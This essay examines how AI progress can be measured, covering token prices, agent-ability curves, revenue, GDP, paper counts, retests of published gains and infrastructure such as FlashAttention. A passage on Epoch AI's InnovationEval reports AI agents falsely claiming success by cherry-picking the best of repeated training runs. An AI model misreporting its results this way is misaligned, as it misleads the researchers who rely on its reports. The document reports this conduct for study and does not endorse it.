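In a well-known study published in the 1990s, the economist William Nordhaus used price to measure progress in lighting. People buy candles, lamp oil and electricity for the light they give, so he calculated the price of the light itself. A 100-watt bulb burning for three hours a night produces about 1.5 million lumen-hours a year (a lumen is a unit of light output). Around 1800, that much light would have required about 17,000 candles, and an average worker would have had to work almost 1,000 hours to buy them. By the 1990s, a worker could buy the same amount of light from a compact fluorescent bulb with about ten minutes' work.

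Conventional price indices missed most of this gain because they largely tracked the price of each product over time. If a new lamp costs the same as an old one but gives ten times as much light, the index stays flat because neither lamp's price has changed.

Light is an unusually good case because it has a natural unit with a true zero, and one lumen-hour is a fairly close substitute for another. But the price of a lumen-hour leaves out smoke and the risk of fire, so it probably understates the benefit of replacing candles.

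### Price per token and price per completed task

The same problem affects the price of AI. In an index that followed each model's own list price per token from January 2025 to July 2026, Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a fall of only 7% a year. Zhu then estimated how the price changed for a given level of capability, using the equation

log price = α + β × capability + δ.

Here β measures how much more sellers charge for a more capable model, and δ has a different value each month. The change in δ is the change in price at constant capability, which fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The average list price rose slightly over the period, so all of this decline came from better models arriving at similar prices. Half of it came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data.

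But capability has no standard unit like the lumen. Zhu estimated capability from benchmark scores, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, and found that six of the ten benchmarks linking older and newer models showed signs consistent with leaked questions. Excluding those six hardly changed the ranking of the models (the correlation was 0.998), but it lowered the estimated fall in price from 40–59% a year to 29–32%. Each range covers three ways of handling errors in the capability estimates. Uncertainty about the distances between models on the capability scale therefore makes a price index uncertain too.

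People also want completed tasks rather than tokens. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses five times as many tokens, the same task costs 2.5 times as much. Zhu tried to build an index per completed task but had token counts from only one period, the summer of 2026, and could not tell from the results whether the index had risen or fallen.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, had better data on token use. They calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by its price per token at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell about fivefold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and about twelvefold a year on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was similar to that for GPQA Diamond, but it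 rested on 13 data points and was consistent with no fall.

As with compute-equivalent gains, there is no single rate at which prices fall. A fivefold fall is a drop of 80% a year, twice Zhu's 40%. The two studies cover different periods, and Gundlach and colleagues followed the models with the best score for their price, while Zhu averaged over the market. The rate also varies with the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the price of the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year and the price of the lowest only 1.7-fold, a drop of about 41%. Epoch AI put the fall at 13-fold a year in September 2026.

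Better technology explains only part of the fall in prices. Hardware has also become cheaper, and competition has reduced sellers' margins. Gundlach and colleagues tried to exclude both effects by adjusting for hardware prices and looking only at models that anyone can download and run, since sellers of these have little room for a markup. After these adjustments, prices still fell about threefold a year, which they attribute to better methods.

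Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as matching the previous year's performance became much cheaper. To see how much progress came from higher spending, Gundlach and colleagues estimated the trend in GPQA Diamond scores with and without holding cost constant. Among the models with the best scores for their price, holding cost constant cut the rate of improvement by about half. The effect was smaller on the other two tests, and it disappeared when they looked only at the seven models that had set new records on GPQA Diamond. This is reasonable evidence that spending accounts for part of the progress on GPQA Diamond, but the share is uncertain.

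Rising costs per task might not make AI less competitive with people. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that these costs have risen because models now take on longer tasks. By its estimate, the leading models do tasks at the limit of their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and this share has not increased. Even if 3% is the cost of a single attempt and half of the attempts fail, the expected cost of a success is about 6% of what a person would cost, provided that retries are independent and checking the result is cheap. But checking is often expensive and could cost more than the model.

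### Ability as spending changes

The three-system example gave each system one score and one cost, but most modern systems can do better on a task when more is spent on it. *Metrics of Agent Ability* (METR, 2026) therefore treats ability as a curve, *s*(*x*), the score at each level of spending *x*. If one agent scores 60% with $1 and 65% with $10, and another scores 40% with $1 and 80% with $10, the first is better on the smaller budget and the second on the larger.

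Evaluators can compare such agents' scores at a fixed budget, or the amounts they must spend to reach a fixed score. Neither comparison is enough when the curves cross, and the first agent may not reach 80% at any budget. METR's more general solution is to state how much a user values a higher score, let each agent spend the amount that suits that user best, and compare the results. The comparison then depends again on whose values are used.

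Human labour offers one possible answer. If *H*(*s*) is what it would cost a person to reach score *s*, the greatest saving from using an agent is

the largest value of *H*(*s*(*x*)) − *x* over all budgets *x*.

Suppose an agent can achieve for $100 what a person would achieve for $1,000, and for $600 what a person would achieve for $1,300. Using the agent saves $900 at the smaller budget and $700 at the larger one, so it is better to stop at $100 and pay a person for any further improvement. But only someone who would otherwise have hired the person gains the full $900. A buyer who values the result at $200 would not have paid a person $1,000 for it, and so gains only $100.

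METR also proposes the "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person who spends the same amount. Agents often do better with small budgets and people with large ones, so the measure shows how far the agents' advantage extends. It stops working once agents do better at every budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the early results underwhelming on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

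### Revenue

Measuring progress by company revenue avoids the need to choose tasks or budgets. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls it his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. Customers who pay more for AI are probably getting something more useful, and revenue has no maximum score. Todd estimates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026.

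Total AI revenue can grow at a rising rate even if each company's growth rate stays the same. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share grew. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 10 and triples it each year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, the total goes from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270, and its annual growth rises from 3.6-fold to 4.8-fold to 6.7-fold. Some of Anthropic's gains may also have come from customers switching from OpenAI, which would not mean AI as a whole had become more useful.

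Annualised rates can overstate growth too. Todd reports that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue tripled in those three months, and it would have to triple in each of the next three quarters to grow 81-fold in a year. He thought that pace was unlikely to continue.

Revenue also measures what customers pay, which can be much less than what they gain. Todd gives the example of a coding task that would cost $30 if a person did it and $0.30 if an AI agent did. Up to $29.70 of the benefit never appears as revenue. If competition halves the agent's price and customers buy the same amount, revenue falls by half even though they are better off. Todd therefore thinks prices probably understate value. But a company can also increase its revenue by charging less than its costs, so revenue has to be compared with spending, which is rising quickly.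 Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### GDP and the case for economic value

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, includes the output of businesses that buy AI as well as those that sell it. The argument for economic measures like GDP is that people's spending shows what they value, so nobody has to decide how many points on a mathematics benchmark equal one point on a coding benchmark. This supports Lewis's view that such measures are the least bad summary of AI progress.

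However, GDP has the same problem as the price of light, because statisticians need price indices to separate growth in output from inflation. Zhu notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks the prices of individual software products without adjusting for quality. If AI makes software much better at the same price, official figures may record little of the gain. In August 2026, Epoch AI estimated that official statistics also understated US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss value from companies such as Nvidia, which design chips but don't manufacture them.

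Even perfect national accounts would lag behind what AI systems can do because adoption is slow. They would also leave out unpriced effects, such as callers' lost time. They give more weight to the wishes of people with more money, so a treatment for a disease of the poor may add less to GDP than a small improvement in advertising.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, raised a different objection in his 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that people could lose the ability to prevent a catastrophe from AI before economic growth accelerates. For example, companies might use their best systems for research before turning them into products, or governments might use them to gain military or political power. Steady GDP growth would then wrongly suggest that there was still time to prevent a catastrophe.

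This is a strong objection to using GDP as a warning sign, but not to using economic value to measure benefits people have already received. Lewis's judgement seems right for that purpose, provided the estimate includes what users gain beyond the price and subtracts the costs to everyone else. No one has yet produced such an estimate for AI as a whole. Revenue is the easiest figure to obtain, but it omits both users' extra gains and the costs to others.

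## Research output as a measure of progress

Revenue and benchmark scores measure the use and performance of AI systems, but not whether researchers understand those systems better than they did a year ago. Knowledge has no natural unit, so people often count research outputs instead, such as papers, citations, code and reported discoveries. Whether those counts measure progress depends on what research progress is.

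### A method that nobody can explain

In 2020 Noam Shazeer, then at Google, found that several new versions of one component of the transformer lowered the models' error in predicting text. He offered no explanation and attributed their success "to divine benevolence". Developers widely adopted one of them anyway. Whether this was research progress depends on which account of progress we accept.

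Dellsén's *Scientific Progress* surveys four accounts of what scientific progress is. It starts with theories of the atom. Dalton thought the atom was indivisible, Thomson found electrons in it, Rutherford found its nucleus, and Bohr revised Rutherford's theory. All their theories were strictly false, but each improved on the one before, so progress can't just mean replacing false theories with true ones.

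On one account, theories progress by getting closer to the truth. Shazeer's result would then count as modest progress because it adds a true statement, that this component lowers the error of these models. If researchers also adopted a wrong explanation for the result, that progress could disappear. However, "closer" is hard to define. Critics object that which of two theories is closer to the truth can change when we describe them in a different language, much as an acceleration in AI can disappear when we measure progress on a different scale.

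Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan defined progress as solving more problems, or more important ones, as judged by the field itself. If the field wants lower error, Shazeer solved a problem. But this definition can also count false solutions to imaginary problems as progress. In the fourteenth century, Nicole Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds, and a theory explaining how would qualify. Problems are also hard to count, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) points out. Newton's mechanics solves one problem if the orbit of Mars counts as a single problem, but infinitely many if the planet's position at each moment counts separately. Similarly, a method that raises scores on 20 benchmarks might have solved one problem or 20.

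Alexander Bird argues that science progresses when it accumulates knowledge, which requires beliefs that are true and justified. Researchers can know that a method works without knowing why, provided their experiments are good enough. If they compared the method with a badly tuned alternative, they might be right only by luck, which Bird would not count as progress.

Dellsén himself prefers to define progress as increased understanding, meaning that people grasp how to correctly explain or reliably predict more of the world. An unexplained method qualifies if researchers can predict where it will work. A long list of tricks, each confirmed only on the model it was tried on, would add knowledge but little understanding. In *Understanding scientific progress*, Dellsén (2021) adds that the results must be public, so that anyone can use them to understand more. By that standard, the findings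 that Anthropic redacted from METR's report are not yet scientific progress, no matter how well Anthropic's staff understand them.

All four accounts can therefore give Shazeer's result some credit, but how much depends on what the result lets people claim and how well they can support it. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a formula for weighing the two:

value of accepting a claim = *a* × information + (1 − *a*) × probability that it is true.

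Information ranges from 0 for a claim that excludes nothing to 1 for a claim that leaves only one possibility. The weight *a*, between 0 and ½, reflects how much risk of error a researcher will accept.

Suppose a method might help models of every size, only small ones, or none. The claim that it helps at least the small ones excludes one of the three possibilities, so its information is 0.5. If *a* is 0.4 and the claim has a 90% chance of being true, its value is 0.74. The claim that the method helps at every size has information of 1 but only a 50% chance of being true, so its value is 0.70. If a test on larger models raises that chance to 60%, the claim's value rises to 0.76 and it becomes the better one to accept. The test has produced progress without a new method, so a count of new methods would miss it.

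### Counting papers and citations

Stanford University's AI Index counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and more than 242,000 in 2023. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025, over twice as many as in 2020.

These figures give every paper the same weight, so they could grow much faster than the number of important papers. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher discussed a supposed regularity called Rousseau's Law, under which the number of important papers is the square root of the total. If this held, the AI Index's figures would imply about 320 important papers in 2013 and 490 in 2023, an increase of about 50%, while the total more than doubled.

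Citation counts give more weight to papers that other researchers use. According to the AI Index, China produced 23.2% of AI publications in 2023 and received 22.6% of citations. These shares can show who receives attention, but they can't show whether the field has sped up, because they always add up to 100%. A widely cited paper may also have led its field in the wrong direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no such indicator can define progress, because none takes account of the papers' content.

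Counts also omit unpublished work, which matters more in AI than in most fields because companies keep many of their methods secret. If researchers moved from universities to companies and stopped publishing, the count could fall while knowledge inside the companies grew.

Duplication inflates paper counts. Two groups may publish the same idea under different names, or one group may divide a single result into several papers. At the 2019 Stanford workshop that Mishra and colleagues summarised, participants asked whether software could separate papers with new ideas from papers that extend existing methods. They also agreed that small improvements often matter, so a filter that kept only papers with new ideas would discard real progress.

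Machine-written text makes papers less work to produce. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that monthly submissions to the online archive arXiv in combinatorics, a branch of mathematics, averaged 368 in 2025, then rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. METR thinks AI is contributing to more mathematical work, but it doesn't treat the number of submissions as a measure of discoveries.

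### Why more papers might not mean more progress

The number of scientific papers published each year increased 500-fold between 1900 and 2015. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, argue that progress over the same period was constant or slowed, and that the growth in papers may be one reason. Scientists can read only so many papers, so as the number grows, they concentrate on those that are already well cited and overlook new ideas. Universities also reward researchers for publishing often, which favours safe projects over risky ones that may yield a single paper after years of work.

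If so, using AI to produce papers faster would make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

The evidence that progress has slowed is suggestive, but each measure has weaknesses. Park and colleagues found that "disruptive" papers make up a shrinking share of the total. They call a paper disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing its sources. By this measure, AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was not disruptive. Critics have also attributed the decline to a plotting error. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a reply on their site, AI as Normal Technology, find the Park team's answer to this criticism broadly convincing but call the result preliminary.

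Another measure is the age of the discoveries that win Nobel prizes. In 1970, 90% of them had been published in the previous 20 years, but by 2015 only 50% had. Either major discoveries have become rarer or committees now take longer to recognise them.

Together, these measures are fairly good evidence that progress has not kept up with the growth in papers and funding. They are much weaker evidence, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept, that total progress has slowed. If the number of papers published each year doubles while the number of breakthroughs stays the same, the share of papers that are breakthroughs halves, but knowledge still grows at the same pace.

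Whether publishing fewer papers would speed up progress depends on the cause of the trend. It would if papers crowd out new ideas. But if the remaining problems are harder, the extra research may be what keeps progress steady, and cutting it would slow progress. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that harder problems are the main cause, because new tools keep opening new fields with easy problems of their own. They concede that harder problems may be part of the cause within a single field, but the evidence they cite does not establish how large a part.

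Their other argument, which does not depend on the number of papers, is that AI could solve problems without leaving behind people who understand the solutions. This happened on a smaller scale with foliations, a topic in geometry. The mathematician William Thurston proved some of the subject's most important theorems, in write-ups that others found hard to follow. Mathematicians began to leave the subject because the most rewarding results had already been proved, and few people now understand the field as it stood then.

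A reader of the essay objected that it describes AI like the language models of July 2025, while the company leaders it criticises were predicting very different systems. This objection fairly limits the argument, but it applies less to the point about understanding, since a more capable system could solve problems even further beyond what people can follow. AI can also help people understand proofs and find errors in code, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend building tools for those purposes.

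They also wrote that progress in the AI field itself seemed mostly flat to observers. This is hard to reconcile with models' rising scores if it refers to capability, but it is more plausible if it refers to explanatory ideas, for which nobody has a good measure.

### Progress per researcher

Nicholas Bloom and three fellow economists offered a more precise version of the claim that science gets less for its effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they define

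research productivity = growth rate of output / research effort.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The growth rate stayed roughly constant, but by the time of their study it took more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain it as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of more than 18, but progress had not slowed because the increase in researchers made up for it.

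Whether research productivity rises or falls can depend on how we measure output. Suppose 10 researchers raise the number of transistors on a chip from 1,000 to 1,400 in a year, and later 180 researchers raise it from 1 million to 1.4 million in a year. If we measure output as the growth rate, it is 40% both times, so productivity per researcher falls 18-fold. If we count transistors added instead, productivity rises from 40 per researcher to about 2,200, a 56-fold increase. Economists use growth rates because they want to explain economic growth, which is measured as a percentage.

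Growth rates are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, and the zero of the Epoch Capabilities Index is arbitrary. The rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 is 15% on the published index, but it would be 67% if Epoch subtracted 100 from every score. Efficiency is a better measure of output because computing has a true zero. If the computing needed for a fixed result fell threefold every year while the number of researchers doubled, research productivity would halve each year. That conclusion would apply only to efficiency research, and it would still depend on which result we held fixed.

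### Retesting published gains

A published gain adds to knowledge only if it is real. Researchers usually show that a new method works by comparing it with an older one, and they have reason to spend more time tuning their own method. When other groups retest the methods under the same conditions, much of the gain often disappears.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim retested methods that teach a network to recognise which images are similar in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020). Papers from the previous four years had claimed large advances, often more than doubling the accuracy of decade-old methods. Some had given the new method a stronger network than the old one or used the test data to choose settings. When the methods used the same network and had an equal search for good settings, the improvements over time were marginal at best.

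A year later, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many proposed changes to the transformer in one shared setup. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. Shazeer's unexplained components were among those that did, which strengthens the case that researchers know these components work. But most of the changes that helped were either minor or came from the codebase Narang's team used, so some of the others may have failed because they did not suit that code.

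Newer research has the same problem. AdamW is the standard optimiser for language models, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers, or parameters, during training. Researchers had claimed that newer optimisers made training 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and varying amounts of training data. The best of the newer ones were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. A speed-up of 1.1 saves about 9% of the training, whereas a twofold speed-up would save half. The transformer's advantage over older designs, by contrast, grew with scale.

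*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al., 2025) found that scores on mathematical reasoning tests changed with the wording of the prompt, the random numbers used to generate answers, and the hardware. Many papers measured gains on AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. If a model has a 40% chance of solving each problem, its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of about nine points. The paper evaluated recent methods in a standard way and found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, brought only modest gains, far below those claimed. The gains from training on worked solutions held up better.

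These four retests show that adding up the gains in published papers can greatly overstate progress. We can't use them to estimate what share of all published gains is false, because researchers tend to retest areas they already suspect. The retests also add knowledge, which a record of new methods would miss.

### Counting discoveries

Counting discoveries instead of papers avoids some of these problems. METR used AI agents to collect and analyse public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and optimisation, to see whether the pace of discovery changed around January 2026. METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

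The change was largest in security. The table shows the number of disclosed vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker might exploit) in four cases. The fourth column scales the 2026 count to a full year.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 | Yearly rate multiplied by | Share credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9 | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 | 11% |
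| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 | 1% |

Each flaw found adds to knowledge, but some matter far more than others. VulnCheck, a security company, found that the number of disclosed flaws grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months. The number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by only 10%, although exploitation can follow months or years after disclosure. Companies have spent heavily on searching for flaws with AI, so the rise in disclosures may partly reflect more effort.

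In mathematics, METR used lists of open problems, which someone had judged important before anyone solved them. AI helped to settle three listed problems in 2026. A mathematician and a Claude model disproved one of them, the Jacobian conjecture, in three or more dimensions. This old conjecture concerns when a function built from polynomials can be reversed. METR considers these results weak evidence of acceleration because solutions are rare. For example, just under two problems a year had been solved from the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100. A longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős shows a clearer rise in solutions, but the dates are unreliable and the pace had already increased in 2024 for unknown reasons.

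METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven optimisation records. The chess program Stockfish, tested on the same machine against a fixed opponent, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a recent increase in that rate. An AI system set a speed record for training a small image classifier, cutting the time by about 23% from 2.59 seconds, but people had made gains of similar size before.

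METR finds this puzzling because researchers and companies have reported many optimisations made with AI. It suggests that AI may be worse at this kind of work, that people may spend less on it, or that companies may be keeping their discoveries secret. The way METR measured progress may also contribute to the contrast between the fields. It counted discoveries in security, and that count can rise simply because more people search. For optimisation, it mostly tracked the best result so far, which does not change when someone finds a second-best method. The records therefore show a real contrast, but it is hard to interpret as a difference in the growth of knowledge.

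### From code to software that people use

Programming shows how much a measured gain can shrink between an intermediate product and a finished one. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

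How much AI coding tools raise output depends on what we count. Developers who adopted all three generations of these tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced 17.3 times as many lines of code. But they made only 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 1.5 times as many projects, and published 1.3 times as many releases (finished versions offered to users).

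Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work that AI does not replace, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose the two have equal weight in the standard formula for combining inputs:

output = (½ × AI^−3 + ½ × human^−3)^(−1/3).

AI input and human effort both start at 1. If AI input rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even with unlimited AI input, output can't rise by more than 26%. This limit would change if people worked differently or AI took over more of the reviewing.

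Developers may adopt new tools when they are about to do more work, and the matching cannot fully rule this out. The researchers found no sign of it in the weeks before adoption, and they ran a similar analysis of tools without AI as a further check. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports a much smaller gain, 3.6% by the end of 2024, but that figure predates the widespread use of coding agents.

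Even when more software is released, people may not use more of it. In four large app stores, the number of new apps grew overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the new apps were poor or people needed more time to find them. They also did not measure software that companies build for internal use, which includes most of the code behind leading AI models.

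### Setting AI a known discovery to match

Epoch AI's InnovationEval directly tests whether AI agents can add to knowledge about AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique and compared the results with those of SDPO, a technique from one human-written paper the models had not seen. In SDPO, a model learns from its own mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

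GPT-5.6 Sol did best. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved 15%. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying methods the model had already learned. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

Both agents nevertheless reported success. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, which makes a useless method look good. A company benefits from the same effect when it submits many versions of a model to a leaderboard. The agents' write-ups described the methods in detail but barely acknowledged earlier work. If someone had posted the write-ups as papers, they would have counted as two new contributions in a tally of publications.

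Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper during training also failed to match its result. Owen and Bye take this as a sign that AI still has difficulty carrying out ideas, even when it does not have to come up with them.

The test covers only one discovery, so its result may not apply to other kinds of research. Owen and Bye also compared the agents with a human project that had already succeeded, whereas many human projects fail. The 15% is a share of one technique's gain, so it does not mean that the agents are 15% as productive as human researchers.

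## Where infrastructure fits in the definition

The agents in Epoch AI's test relied on chips and software that others had built, as most human researchers do. Analysts rarely mention this infrastructure when they measure AI progress, although nearly every result depends on it. How they treat it changes how much progress they attribute to better ideas.

### One experiment, layer by layer

Suppose a researcher thinks a small change to the transformer would make it more accurate and wants to test the idea on a small language model.

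She first describes the network in a framework, a library of ready-made parts for building and training models. Without a framework, she would have to write every part herself in a general-purpose language such as C++, as most neural network researchers did in the early 1990s. All 23 model builders interviewed by Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell relied on free, open-source tools. In June 2022, 62% of the public code for research papers used PyTorch, a framework developed largely at Meta.

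To train the model, she needs to know how its error changes with each parameter. If a model predicts *wx* and the right answer is *y*, the squared error is (*wx* − *y*)², and its slope with respect to *w* is 2*x*(*wx* − *y*). A real network chains many such steps together. The framework's automatic differentiation calculates all the slopes at once, using a few times as much computation as running the model once. Without it, she could either derive the formulas by hand and redo them after every change to the network, or nudge one parameter at a time and rerun the model, which would take 100 million runs per training step for a model with 100 million parameters.

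A machine learning framework sends each operation to a kernel, a small program written for a particular kind of chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). If nobody has written a fast kernel for a researcher's new operation, she has to write one, often in Nvidia's CUDA language, or accept a slow experiment.

Larger experiments run on a cluster of linked computers. A scheduler puts jobs in a queue, assigns them to free chips and can restart them when a machine fails. Without a scheduler, researchers have to agree on who uses which machine, and someone has to check on overnight runs.

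She also needs data, and can download a public collection of text instead of gathering and cleaning her own. An experiment tracker such as Weights & Biases records the settings and results of every run. A spreadsheet could do the same job, but people forget to fill it in, and then can't tell which settings produced their best result. To compare her model with other people's, she uses a shared benchmark and harness. If she wrote her own test, a higher score might be due to differences in the test rather than the model.

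Finally, she posts the paper on arXiv, the code on GitHub and the trained model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. Without these services, she might wait months for a journal to publish the paper, and her readers would have to rebuild the experiment from a written description.

### FlashAttention as a test case

Better infrastructure could be progress in itself, an input to progress or a condition for it. The more researchers have of an input, the more it helps, and they can often make up for having less by using more of something else. A condition is something a result can't happen without. FlashAttention, a free GPU kernel, has been all three, or close to it.

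Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. It compares every token with every other, so an input of 1,000 tokens produces a table of a million scores, and an input of 10,000 produces 100 million. GPUs have a large main memory and a much smaller on-chip memory that is about ten times as fast. Standard attention code writes the whole table to main memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, writes the weights, and reads them back to calculate the output.

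Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, avoided most of this traffic by working on small blocks that fit in the fast memory. The difficulty is that each weight depends on a whole row of scores. If *x*ⱼ is the score for token *j* and *v*ⱼ is the information that token carries, then

output = Σ e^(*x*ⱼ) *v*ⱼ / Σ e^(*x*ⱼ).

But a computer can build up both sums one block at a time, so it only has to keep the running totals. FlashAttention also rescales these totals as it goes so that the exponentials don't become too large to store. Training uses the scores again to calculate the slopes, and FlashAttention recalculates them instead of storing them. The table compares the two methods on attention in a medium-sized GPT-2 model.

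| | Standard | FlashAttention | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 | 13% more |
| Slow memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 | 89% less |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 times as fast |

FlashAttention is efficiency progress if we count time or money, but not if we count arithmetic operations, as compute-equivalent gains usually do, because it uses slightly more of them. It also speeds up a whole model less than it speeds up attention alone. With FlashAttention, GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as with two common implementations, and BERT, an older language model, trained 15% faster than the previous record.

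FlashAttention computes the same function as standard attention, so substituting it in a finished model doesn't make the model more capable on inputs that both methods can handle. However, its memory use grows in proportion to input length, while that of standard attention grows with the square of the length. This let Dao and colleagues train a transformer on inputs of 16,000 tokens. It scored 61.4% on Path-X, a yes-or-no test of whether a path connects two points in an image, where no transformer had previously beaten chance. That is modest capability progress. The project also produced knowledge, including a proof that no exact method can do fundamentally better on memory traffic for every size of fast memory.

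FlashAttention was an input for people who later trained models with it, because it let them run more experiments on the same chips. For very long contexts, it was closer to a condition. The essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* dates the sudden growth in context lengths to its introduction. The timing doesn't prove that FlashAttention was necessary, since developers might have found another way to save memory. It also removed only the memory obstacle. As *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) explains, the amount of arithmetic still grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length quadruples it.

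The same tool can therefore count as progress, an input or a condition, depending on the result being considered. This is a problem only if an analyst adds up the gains counted under each label. If faster training leads to a better model, counting both the speed and the model counts the same gain twice. Economists avoid this in GDP by counting the bread but not the flour used to make it.

Some infrastructure work is needed just to benefit from new hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs doubled the speed of matrix multiplication, but other parts of the chip improved less. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), calculating exponentials then became one of the main bottlenecks in attention, so FlashAttention-4 had to approximate many of them. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports a further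 average speedup of 7.3%, although one of the four kinds of calculation tested became 1.5% slower. Ten successive gains of 7.3% would double the speed, even though each would hardly show on a chart of AI progress.

### What ends up in the remainder

Economists estimate how much economic growth came from more labour and capital, and often attribute the rest to better technology. That remainder also contains anything they failed to count. "Algorithmic progress" in AI is usually a remainder of the same kind, the part of AI's improvement that growth in training compute doesn't explain.

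Suppose a company trains one model in each of two years, using 1,000 GPU-hours each time. Matching the second model with the first year's tools would have taken 6,000 GPU-hours. An analyst who counts only GPU-hours concludes that algorithms improved sixfold. But if better kernels let each GPU do three times as many useful operations per hour, an analyst who compares the same two models by operations finds only a twofold improvement. If better data contributed a factor of 1.5 to that, only a 1.33-fold improvement is left to attribute to algorithms.

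Outside analysts often estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their maximum speed, the training time and an assumed utilization rate. If better software keeps the chips busier than analysts assume, they underestimate compute and overestimate algorithmic progress.

Other tools affect the remainder without changing the computing used in the final run. An experiment tracker, for example, might help researchers find better settings. It makes sense to call the result a better method, but a forecaster who attributes all such gains to ideas might wrongly expect them to continue if the tools stopped improving.

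The usual formula for combining inputs makes this harder to see. It multiplies them together, for example as

progress = *A* × computing^a × data^b × labour^c,

where *A* stands for everything else. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell object that this treats the inputs as independent, when several of them rely on the same software. They prefer a map of dependencies, in which frameworks depend on compilers (programs that translate code for a chip), and compilers depend on the chips. Such a map shows what would stop working if a layer disappeared, but it can't show how much progress each layer produced.

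AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, is an extreme case. Its design and training method would have looked familiar to a neural network researcher in 1989, but by 2012 chips were faster, hard drives were bigger, and Nvidia had made GPUs easier to program. The creators of ImageNet, the dataset used to train it, had collected pictures through image search engines and paid people online to check the labels. On this view, much of the credit belongs to thousands of engineers who made separate improvements that nobody would call breakthroughs, and AlexNet's three creators combined them.

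This history is good evidence that infrastructure was necessary, but we can't use it to determine what share of the progress to attribute to infrastructure. If AlexNet needed both GPUs and ImageNet, taking away either would have lost the whole gain. We could then attribute 100% of the gain to GPUs, 100% to ImageNet, and 100% to the three people who built the network.

### The hardware lottery

Infrastructure also affects which ideas get a fair test. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals.

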